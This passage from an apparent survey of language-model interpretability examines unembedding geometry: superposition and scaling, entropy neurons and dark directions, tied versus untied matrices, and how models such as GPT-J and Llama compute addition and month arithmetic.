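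In the worked example, whitening turns the four token vectors into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the cosine between "dog" and "cat" falls from 0.17 to 0. In the free-context model, whitening keeps the patterns but removes their strengths, so it loses the information that "dog" shares more contexts with "cat" than with "oak". If the table has the maximum of V − 1 patterns, whitening makes all pairs of tokens equally far apart, regardless of the text.

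The steering result adds less evidence than it seems to. Adding C⁻¹x to the final hidden state changes the logit difference between "King" and "king" by exactly the causal inner product of x with u_King − u_king, so the steering test measures the same near-perpendicularity again. The alignment of word pairs is better evidence, because Park and colleagues compared it with random pairs. Their finding that the French-to-Spanish direction separates hidden states from French and Spanish Wikipedia pages is also better evidence, because that test doesn't use an inner product between concepts. The criticism undermines perpendicularity as evidence of meaning, but not the evidence that the concept directions exist.

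*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the causal inner product to place contexts and tokens in one space. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) instead whitens the hidden representations of image classifiers. The two methods can give different results. In the worked example, if we transform the hidden states so that their mean square is the same in every direction, and adjust the token vectors to keep the logits fixed, "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.33, the same as their rows in the centred table. Three reasonable conventions therefore give cosines of 0, 0.17 and 0.33 for the same function.

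### Crowding

When tokens outnumber dimensions, their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. For V vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is at least

√((V − d)/(d(V − 1))),

which is close to 1/√d when V is much larger than d. With 50,000 tokens, it is 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.015 for 4,096. The expression under the root is also the lowest possible average of the squared cosines.

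In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that this crowding helps explain why wider language models have lower loss. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. In their toy network, each input contains a few of n features, some of which appear more often than others. The network uses the same matrix to compress the input to d numbers and to reconstruct it.

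Strong weight decay made the network represent only the most frequent features, and its loss then came from the features it did not represent. How this loss fell with the network's width, d, depended on the feature frequencies. When Liu and colleagues pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, all the features overlapped and the loss fell roughly as 1/d. With 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. The loss fell faster than this when the frequencies were very skewed.

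They then examined the unembeddings of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, treating each token as a feature. Every token had a nonzero vector, and the mean squared cosine between token vectors roughly followed 1/d, where d is the model's width, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Across the four families and four datasets, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

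### Whether overlap causes the loss

Random directions also have a mean squared cosine of almost exactly 1/d, so the measured trend shows that the token vectors spread over most of the available dimensions, but not that training packed them better than chance would. The shared vector that may inflate Guha's overlap scores could also dominate this measure. Even an average cosine of 0.1, at the low end for the high-overlap models, implies a mean squared cosine of at least 0.01, about eight times 1/768.

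The link between overlap and loss is based on a simplified case where the hidden state points exactly along the correct token's vector. If a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary would give the correct token a probability of one half without overlap, random overlaps would add about 0.039 nats to the loss at 768 dimensions and 0.007 nats at 4,096. Comparing these predicted increases with real losses would be a stricter test than comparing exponents.

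Wider models also have larger attention and MLP layers, and usually more of them. Liu and colleagues find that parameters grow roughly as the 2.5th power of width, so an exponent of 0.35 in parameters, as in the Chinchilla scaling law, corresponds to about 0.88 in width. Any explanation of the parameter exponent would also explain the width exponent. The researchers acknowledge that they left out losses from the transformer layers and could only argue informally that these should be of similar size.

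The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of the unembedding but do not identify what causes the loss to fall. It calls for experiments that change width or feature statistics and check the predicted effect. Godey and Artzi's head-rank experiment is close to such a test. If a quantity improved in proportion to 1/rank, 98% of its total gain would occur between ranks 32 and 1,024, close to the 95% they found for accuracy. But the rank also affects the training signal, so the agreement does not isolate overlap as the cause.

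*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) supports part of the toy-model account. As width increases, the toy network goes through a continuous transition from representing some features to representing all of them, and the loss falls as 1/d only above the critical width. Above that width, the loss also grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas Liu and colleagues found it roughly proportional to that number in tests with up to about seven active at once. Neither result covers a network that has to work out which features are present.

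### Which way the influence runs

In the free-context model, W_U and H are two factors of one table, and neither arrangement causes the other. We would therefore expect the unembedding and hidden states of a trained network to match closely if both had simply adapted to the text.

Subspace collapse is especially weak evidence that the unembedding shaped the layers. If the unembedding is frozen at random vectors, with at least as many dimensions as tokens, and only the hidden states are trained, as free parameters, then as weight decay approaches zero, the best direction for each hidden state depends only on which tokens can follow its context. Contexts with the same possible next tokens therefore collapse together under any such unembedding.

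Structure that the table of next-token statistics does not predict, such as the circles in modular addition, is more informative, but it is evidence first about the layers and how they train. To attribute an algorithm to the readout, researchers still need an experiment that changes the readout.

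## Directions the unembedding barely reads

Token vectors spread unevenly over most of the available dimensions. A trained model can have a few directions along which the token vectors hardly differ, so moving the hidden state along one of them barely changes any logit. Layers still write in these directions, and what they write can affect the prediction indirectly.

### What a singular value measures

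A singular value decomposition of the unembedding gives d perpendicular directions in hidden space, each with a singular value σ. Moving the hidden state one unit along a direction changes the logits by amounts whose squares add up to σ². With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the typical change in a single logit is σ/√50,000, or about σ/224. As with angles, analysts fold the gains of the final normalization into the matrix before computing the decomposition.

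In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the 768 singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. The values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions that the unembedding barely reads. They call these directions the unembedding's effective null space.

A random matrix of the same size has no such directions, because its smallest singular value is about 78% of its largest, so training must have produced them. One likely reason is that hidden states have large values along these directions that are unrelated to the next token, so any weight the unembedding gave them would add noise to the logits. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, also seems to contribute. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version with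 dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest among the ten or so smallest.

### How an unread direction lowers confidence

These directions affect the output through the final normalization. If a hidden state has a component of 3 in the directions that the unembedding reads and nothing elsewhere, normalizing it to length 1 turns the 3 into 1. If a layer first adds a component of 4 in an unread direction, the length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, and normalizing turns the 3 into 3/5, or 0.6. Every logit is then 40% smaller. RMSNorm sets the length to √d instead of 1, but the logits shrink by the same percentage.

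If the original logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The new logits are 2.4, 1.2 and 0, with probabilities of 0.718, 0.216 and 0.065. The prediction is less confident, but the order of the tokens is the same. Only output biases, which do not shrink with the hidden state, could change the order.

This route suits a single neuron because a neuron always writes along the same vector. To lower confidence through directions the unembedding reads strongly, the neuron would have to write against the leading token, which changes with the context. A component in a direction the unembedding barely reads lowers confidence whichever token is leading.

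### Entropy neurons

Earlier work by Katz and Belinkov and by Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 with large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits. Gurnee's group named them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each last-layer neuron's output weights by the unembedding and measured how much the result varied across the vocabulary. They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small with large weights and little variation. These neurons write almost entirely into the effective null space.

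They then fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the divisor in the final normalization frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it reduced the effect of the entropy neurons by about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and by 30 to 40% in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B. These percentages compare average absolute changes in loss, so they only roughly separate the effect that passes through the normalization from the effect that reaches the logits directly. In the Pythia and Gemma models, more than half of the effect seems to be direct.

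The strongest of the six neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

It also takes part in copying. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, the neuron became more active during the repeat. Holding its activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, and by up to 20% for naturally repeated phrases.

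Induction heads help drive this response. Forcing the most important one to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over the repeated text cut the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mainly to a general sign that text is repeating, and much less to the particular token that the head copies. Other layers probably pass this signal along, because the head's direct contribution to the neuron was often in the opposite direction. The copying circuit thus also sets the model's confidence, through a neuron that writes to directions the unembedding barely reads.

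### Later tests of entropy neurons

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into a large set of candidate features. In a late layer, only 0.4% of the features had more than a fifth of their input weights' norm in the ten directions the unembedding reads least. Removing some of these features changed the output's entropy much more than removing random features did, and the effect shrank substantially when they froze the normalization. Other features in the same directions had almost no effect on entropy. Stolfo worked on both studies, so this extends the earlier work to a newer model but is not an independent replication.

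*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the role of normalization by removing it from GPT-2. The resulting models were overconfident, as expected if entropy neurons no longer worked. Switching off the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium gave the models with and without LayerNorm matching entropies of about 2.785. Their losses still differed by about 0.06, so losing these neurons does not fully explain the overconfidence.

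*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons in models before and after post-training. The two sets largely overlapped and had similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because the same neuron can be more or less active after post-training, and comparing output weights would not reveal this.

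### Storing spare attention

The same part of the spectrum has another use in earlier layers. An attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the positions it can attend to, even when none of them is useful. Many heads put the spare weight on the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023 and named it an attention sink.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) divides the singular directions of LLaMA2's unembedding into 20 equal bands and calls the band with the smallest singular values dark. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP layer writes a very large vector at the start token, almost all of it in the dark band. Attention heads with nothing to retrieve attend to this vector, and the last few layers erase it before the unembedding.

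Cancedda's experiments linked the dark band to attention sinks, although Cancedda had expected it to hold information about the wider text, where it would not interfere with the next token. Removing the dark band at the start marker alone raised the loss sharply, while swapping dark components between texts at all other positions did not. With the dark band intact, removing another 25% of the spectrum after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

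A few other tokens attract attention from many positions and have unusually large dark components. Cancedda left open whether they are additional sinks in the first version of the paper, but judged it likely in the published version. All these experiments used LLaMA2 models without instruction tuning, and Cancedda warned that other models might handle spare attention differently.

### Information from the context

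Results from newer models support Cancedda's original expectation. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, and swapped the dark components between strings at positions other than the first. In Qwen3-8B, making this swap in four consecutive early or middle layers reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero. The effect was milder in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

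They then used questions with a passage that contradicts common knowledge, and yes-or-no questions about facts on cities, with no passage. This time they shuffled the dark components among the positions of each text in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction. In Qwen3-8B, matching the damage from 205 dark directions took 2,648 middle ones. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer given in the passage or, for the city questions, the correct answer.

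| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle shuffled | Dark shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Passage, NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Passage, ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | City facts, no passage | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passage, NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passage, ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | City facts, no passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

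Increasing the dark components' share of the hidden state made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the effect reversed at higher strengths. Reducing their share made the models follow it less often.

These results are compatible with Cancedda's measurements of average loss on ordinary text. In Kuleshova's experiments, that loss also stayed close to normal for most layers, and the role of the dark directions became visible when copying was tested separately. The two studies also used different models, but the dark directions seem to carry information about context in LLaMA2 as well. Kuleshova and colleagues used the dark share of the hidden state to detect answers that a passage does not support. For Llama-2-7B, this method ranked an unsupported answer above a supported one 72% of the time, compared with 50% when they used middle directions. This is only a correlation,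 and they do not yet know how the dark directions help retrieve information. They suspect that later attention heads read them.

The unembedding still reads dark directions to some extent. At the last layer of Qwen3-8B, they held 77% of the hidden state's length and contributed 11% of the logit vector's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 58% and 25%. By the arithmetic in the example with 3 and 4, dark components of this size shrink the visible part by about 36% in Qwen3-8B and 19% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablations with frozen normalization could show whether these models adjust the shrinkage from one context to another.

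### What the logit lens misses

A table of logit contributions, like the one for the toy model with "the", "cat" and "sat", divides every part of the stream by the same final normalization factor. An entropy neuron's row in this table would be close to zero. The full logit lens recalculates the normalization, so it would show the drop in confidence from one layer to the next, but not its cause. It would also show almost none of the information that Qwen3-8B needs for copying, because that information lies in directions that barely affect the logits. A tuned lens could recover some of it because its learned map can send an unread direction to one that affects the logits.

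These findings also suggest that the unembedding could affect how a network learns to control its confidence. If all the unembedding's singular values were equal, no neuron could change the hidden state's length without also favouring some tokens over others, so the network might control confidence in another way. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that control confidence through directions the unembedding does read, by moving predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. To test whether the unembedding has this effect, researchers could train a network with a frozen random unembedding, which has no unread directions, and then look for entropy neurons. No one appears to have done so.

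### Whether tied models have less room

In an untied model, the embedding can write strongly in a direction that the unembedding doesn't read, so the first layers can use that information without it directly affecting the logits. Tying the two matrices mostly prevents this, because a direction that separates the token vectors at the input also separates them at the output. An exception can occur when the final normalization has a gain near zero for a coordinate, because that coordinate then has little direct effect on the logits.

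LLaMA2 doesn't tie its embedding and unembedding. In the 7B and 13B models, the attention-sink vector lies in directions that are weak in both matrices. In the 70B model, it lies in directions that are weak only in the unembedding. Tying the matrices would largely prevent this mismatch.

A tied model's layers can still write in directions where its token vectors have almost no component. GPT-2 and Gemma are both tied and have entropy neurons. Tying doesn't predict how strongly these neurons depend on normalization. The dependence was strong in GPT-2 Small (tied) and LLaMA2 7B (untied), and weaker in Gemma 2B (tied) and Pythia (untied).

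Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) made the closest matched comparison in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They measured the unembedding's effective rank, which is 100% when all the singular values are equal and falls as a few of them dominate.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Hidden dimensions | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 64 | 56.2% | 48.7% |
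| 28 million | 384 | 81.0% | 74.4% |
| 75 million | 768 | 87.6% | 84.6% |

The tied models' singular values are more even, as one would expect if inputs and outputs together need more of the directions. However, effective rank is a poor measure of the smallest values. A matrix with 756 equal singular values and 12 zeros would still have an effective rank of 98.4%. Training settings can also affect effective rank more than tying does, since it ranged from about 40 to 80% among 28-million-parameter models with similar losses.

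A vector shared by all tokens can also lower effective rank without affecting any probability. At 75 million parameters, the average cosine between token vectors was 0.56 with tying and 0.66 without, so the shared vector seems to be smaller in the tied models. This is consistent with the high overlap Guha found in tied models by comparing input matrices, because a tied input matrix is also an output matrix, and output matrices can have high overlap even without tying.

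No published study appears to have counted the weakly read directions in matched tied and untied models. The two OLMo-1B models that Lopardo and colleagues compared would be a good place to start. The smallest singular values of each model's unembedding matrix would show how many such directions it has, and ablations with frozen normalization would show whether its neurons use them.

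## Arithmetic inside language models

The closest matches between output vectors and an algorithm come from small networks trained only on modular addition. Language models also learn to add, but they learn from ordinary text and have dozens of layers and a vocabulary made up mostly of words. Their developers choose how to split numbers into tokens, which determines the number tokens that the unembedding scores.

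### Whole numbers or digits

Llama 3.1 8B has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so it answers 47 + 85 in one step, by ranking "132" above every other token. Gemma 2 has number tokens only for single digits, so it has to output "1", "3" and "2" in turn. Each step is a choice among ten digits, but now the layers have to work out the carries. They have to do this before the model writes the first digit, because that digit can depend on a carry from the units. In 47 + 53, for example, the units carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds to give the leading 1.

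Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with one token per digit and all three output digits produced at once. On 047 + 085, the first layer adds each column separately, which gives 0, 12 and 12, and detects which sums are at least ten. Attention in the second layer passes this information one column to the left, to show where a 1 must be added. The final MLP adds these 1s, which changes the sums' last digits from 0, 2, 2 to 1, 3, 2.

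Kruthoff tested the last step by switching off the final MLP. On sums like this one, where both the tens and the units reach ten, the units digit was still right 99% of the time, but the tens digit was right only 1% of the time and the hundreds digit 14%. Adding 1 to those two digits afterwards made them right in 99% and 86% of cases, so the rest of the network had done everything except the carrying.

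The procedure did not extend to longer numbers unless training included a few of them. Kruthoff found the same steps in small models that generate text from left to right, and suggestive evidence of them in three language models with 7 billion parameters. The embedding and unembedding were of little interest. This is unsurprising, because a model with 12 token vectors in 128 dimensions can produce almost any pattern of digit logits.

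A model that outputs a whole number at once can avoid carries by adding angles, as small networks do in modular addition. On a circle with period T, the angle completes one turn every T integers, so it encodes a number's remainder on division by T.

| Period | 47 | 85 | 47 + 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 47 | 85 | 32 |

If the output vectors of the number tokens contain these four circles with equal weight, the logit of 132 is 2.9 higher than those of 131 and 133, whereas the period-100 circle alone would give a lead of 0.002. The lead over 122 and 142 is only 0.19, because they differ from 132 only on the period-100 circle. The number 32 has the same position as 132 on all four circles, so the model needs a separate signal of size to distinguish them.

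### Periodic patterns in the logits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 XL, a tied model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding, as the logit lens does, and split the resulting number logits into waves over the integers. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, as did waves with long periods, which favour numbers of roughly the right size. For example, on 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all the even numbers.

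They then removed either the long periods (above about 10) or the short ones from the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Periods removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The MLPs therefore mainly supply the size of the answer, while attention contributes more to the remainders. The model's errors fit this division. Removing long periods from the MLPs put the answer off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the last digit right, while removing short periods from attention produced errors of less than 6.

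The unembedding defines these components, because each filter makes the smallest change to a layer's output that removes the chosen periods from the number logits. But the unembedding doesn't force the model to use them. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions and only 521 number tokens in this range, so it could also produce almost any other pattern of number logits.

Other models make the errors one would expect from circles like these. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples followed by a sum, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The same was true of every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

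The same study comes close to testing a designed readout. GPT-2 Small reached a test accuracy of 54% when trained from scratch on the sums. It reached 100% in all five runs when its token vectors were copied from a pretrained model and frozen, with all other weights starting at random. Well-arranged token vectors therefore made it much easier for training to find a solution. However, GPT-2 normally uses the same vectors for input and output (tied embeddings), so the experiment does not separate the two roles. An untied version with pretrained vectors at only one end would show which role matters.

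### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three untied models without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98% of the time, GPT-J 81% and Pythia 6.9B 77%. They describe each number n by nine values: n itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle as n increases, and combining it with n makes a helix. Including n distinguishes numbers such as 32 and 132, which have the same cosines and sines.

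Researchers tested this description in GPT-J by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the hidden state at that position with one rebuilt from the nine values for the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2. Restoring the full original hidden state raised it by 8.3, while using a state rebuilt from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.1.

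In GPT-J, attention heads carry both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The sum therefore does not have to start out in a form that the unembedding can decode directly, because nine more layers process it first.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock, but they could not isolate the multiplication that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, and they suggest the model may combine several methods.

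### Six months after August

Questions about months are a better test of the readout's influence, because the possible answers form a cycle of twelve. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14, and converting 14 to February. A network could instead solve such questions by rotating around a circle with period 12, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does with 113 numbers.

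For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the hidden state that carries a single variable, such as the starting month. They tested each set by copying that part of the hidden state from one question into another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. This copying worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer itself began to work reliably.

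Swaps between tasks show that the answer to a month question is still a number at this point. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model say "February" about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the other direction, copying the result of the August question into an addition problem produced 14 or 114 in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September, so the copied result cannot be only a position on a circle with period 12.

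Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 14 and 114 occupy the same position on all of them, which explains the strange answer 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it reasons about months.

Some wrong answers arise after the addition. When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model can compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate results from month questions the model got wrong into addition problems, the correct sum appeared 63% of the time. They did not determine how the later layers convert the sum to a month. The model is poor at explicit arithmetic modulo 12, so it may have learned which month goes with each sum instead of a general rule for remainders.

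### Twenty-eight neurons

Most of layer 18's contribution comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among these 28.

The neurons fall into clusters, one for each period. Within a cluster, each neuron writes a vector in the plane of one circle, and the sum of these vectors points at the angle of the answer. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two functions of its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one function responds to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number being added. These neurons let the network multiply its inputs directly, as the Clock formula requires. On plain addition problems, however, both functions respond to both numbers.

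Feucht and colleagues also moved the hidden state to new positions on the circles, using directions found with addition problems alone. The answers about months, weekdays and hours changed as predicted, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study for general readers, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. The later layers may also rely on information outside these circles. The swaps between tasks are better evidence, because they used hidden states the model itself produced.

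### What a cyclic answer set leaves open

Llama represents months on a circle. Feucht and colleagues found one circle for the starting month, at the position of that word, and another for the answer, at the last position. But the answer's circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model does the addition.

The same variable in layer 18 leads to "14" in one prompt and "February" in another, so it cannot be tailored to the output vectors of either. This holds however the twelve month vectors are arranged in the unembedding, because later layers can convert the sum to match them. The result is strong evidence that the geometry of a task's answers does not determine how a network computes them.

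Depth probably explains much of the contrast with modular addition. In Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network, the MLP that computes the sum writes directly to the unembedding, whereas Llama has about a dozen layers after layer 18. The small network also learned only one task, while Llama can reuse a skill it needs for ordinary numbers. Goodfire suggests that having limited parameters encourages such reuse.

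The number tokens are also outputs, though, so their vectors may have influenced the addition procedure that the model reuses for month questions. The study examined one finished model, so it cannot determine whether they did. Training produced a solution other than a rotation with period 12, but the study does not show that such a rotation was impossible.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, interpret arithmetic in similar models very differently. They studied the four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, all of which are untied. In their account, a model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. The bag contains many simple rules, each of which makes the right answer slightly more likely.

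One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68, it raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Nikankin and colleagues used the unembedding to find which numbers each neuron promotes. Some neurons that respond to only one of the two inputs promote no plausible answers and seem to prepare information for later layers.

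About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these matched at least one predefined rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

Much of this evidence is compatible with an algorithm based on circles. Two of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found track parity, and one of them responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one. This neuron follows a simple rule, but it also supplies one coordinate of the sum when combined with the neurons for other periods. Switching off only the two parity neurons shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected from such an algorithm.

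The errors are also consistent with both accounts. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems answered wrongly had more matching neurons than those answered correctly, although they had expected errors where too few rules applied. In the wrongly answered problems, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. An imprecise sum of circles would have the same effect.

The reuse of neurons across months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers is evidence for a general addition procedure rather than separate rules for each task. But this evidence covers only addition and mainly one layer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Neurons that respond to a range of results are also harder to describe in terms of short periods. The likeliest explanation for all these findings is that addition relies mainly on a shared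 periodic procedure, while narrower rules help determine the size of the answer and support other operations.

### Changing the number tokens

According to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), periodic token vectors alone are weak evidence of an algorithm. Even a count of how often each number occurs in web text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people favour round numbers. A recurrent network trained on the same text had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer did, but a linear classifier could not recover a number's last digit from the recurrent network's vectors. With the transformer's vectors, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

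Fu and colleagues then trained transformers with 300 million parameters on addition alone, and this time the choice of tokens made a large difference. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into groups of three, each output token was a remainder modulo 1,000. In 123,847 + 241,385, for example, the last groups add up to 1,232, so the model has to output 232 and carry 1. With both optimizers they tried, a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 could be recovered almost perfectly from the vectors the model learned.

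When every number and every sum fit in one token, the vectors varied between runs, and the classifiers stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run generalized to new sums and another did not. The single-token setup changed the output task, because a sum below 1,000 never wraps around. Fu and colleagues argue that wrapping around leads a model to learn remainders.

A second comparison split the same six-digit sums into tokens in two ways. Models learned periodic vectors when each token was a group of three digits, but not when each token was a whole six-digit number. However, the second vocabulary was hundreds of times larger, so each token got far fewer examples, the same complication as in SpamLang. The models also had tied embedding and unembedding weights, and changing the tokens changed both the input and the output. These experiments show that tokenization can determine which representation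 a model learns, but not how much of the effect comes from the unembedding.

A model can also learn circles from pretraining on text, without a task whose outputs wrap around. Llama 3 8B has a token for every number below 1,000, yet these remainders can be read from its number vectors almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary text can teach this structure through the words and other numbers that appear near each number.

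Other designs replace the number tokens' vectors altogether. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One, xVal, stores a number as the length of a vector. Because normalization interferes with length, xVal has to scale all its inputs to between −5 and 5.

The other design, Fourier number embeddings (FoNE), represents each number with fixed pairs of cosines and sines whose periods are based on powers of ten. Its readout compares pairs of coordinates from the final hidden state with the encodings of the digits 0 to 9, which yields all the digits of the answer at once. Addition in such an encoding needs no carries, but Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut, because each pair in the product's encoding depends on many pairs in the inputs' encodings.

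FoNE makes one algorithm for addition unusually convenient at both the input and the output of the network. Better arithmetic with FoNE could therefore come from inputs that already contain the necessary angles, a readout that accepts them, or the match between the two. Training one model with ordinary number tokens at the input and FoNE's readout, and another with FoNE's inputs and an ordinary unembedding, would separate these effects.
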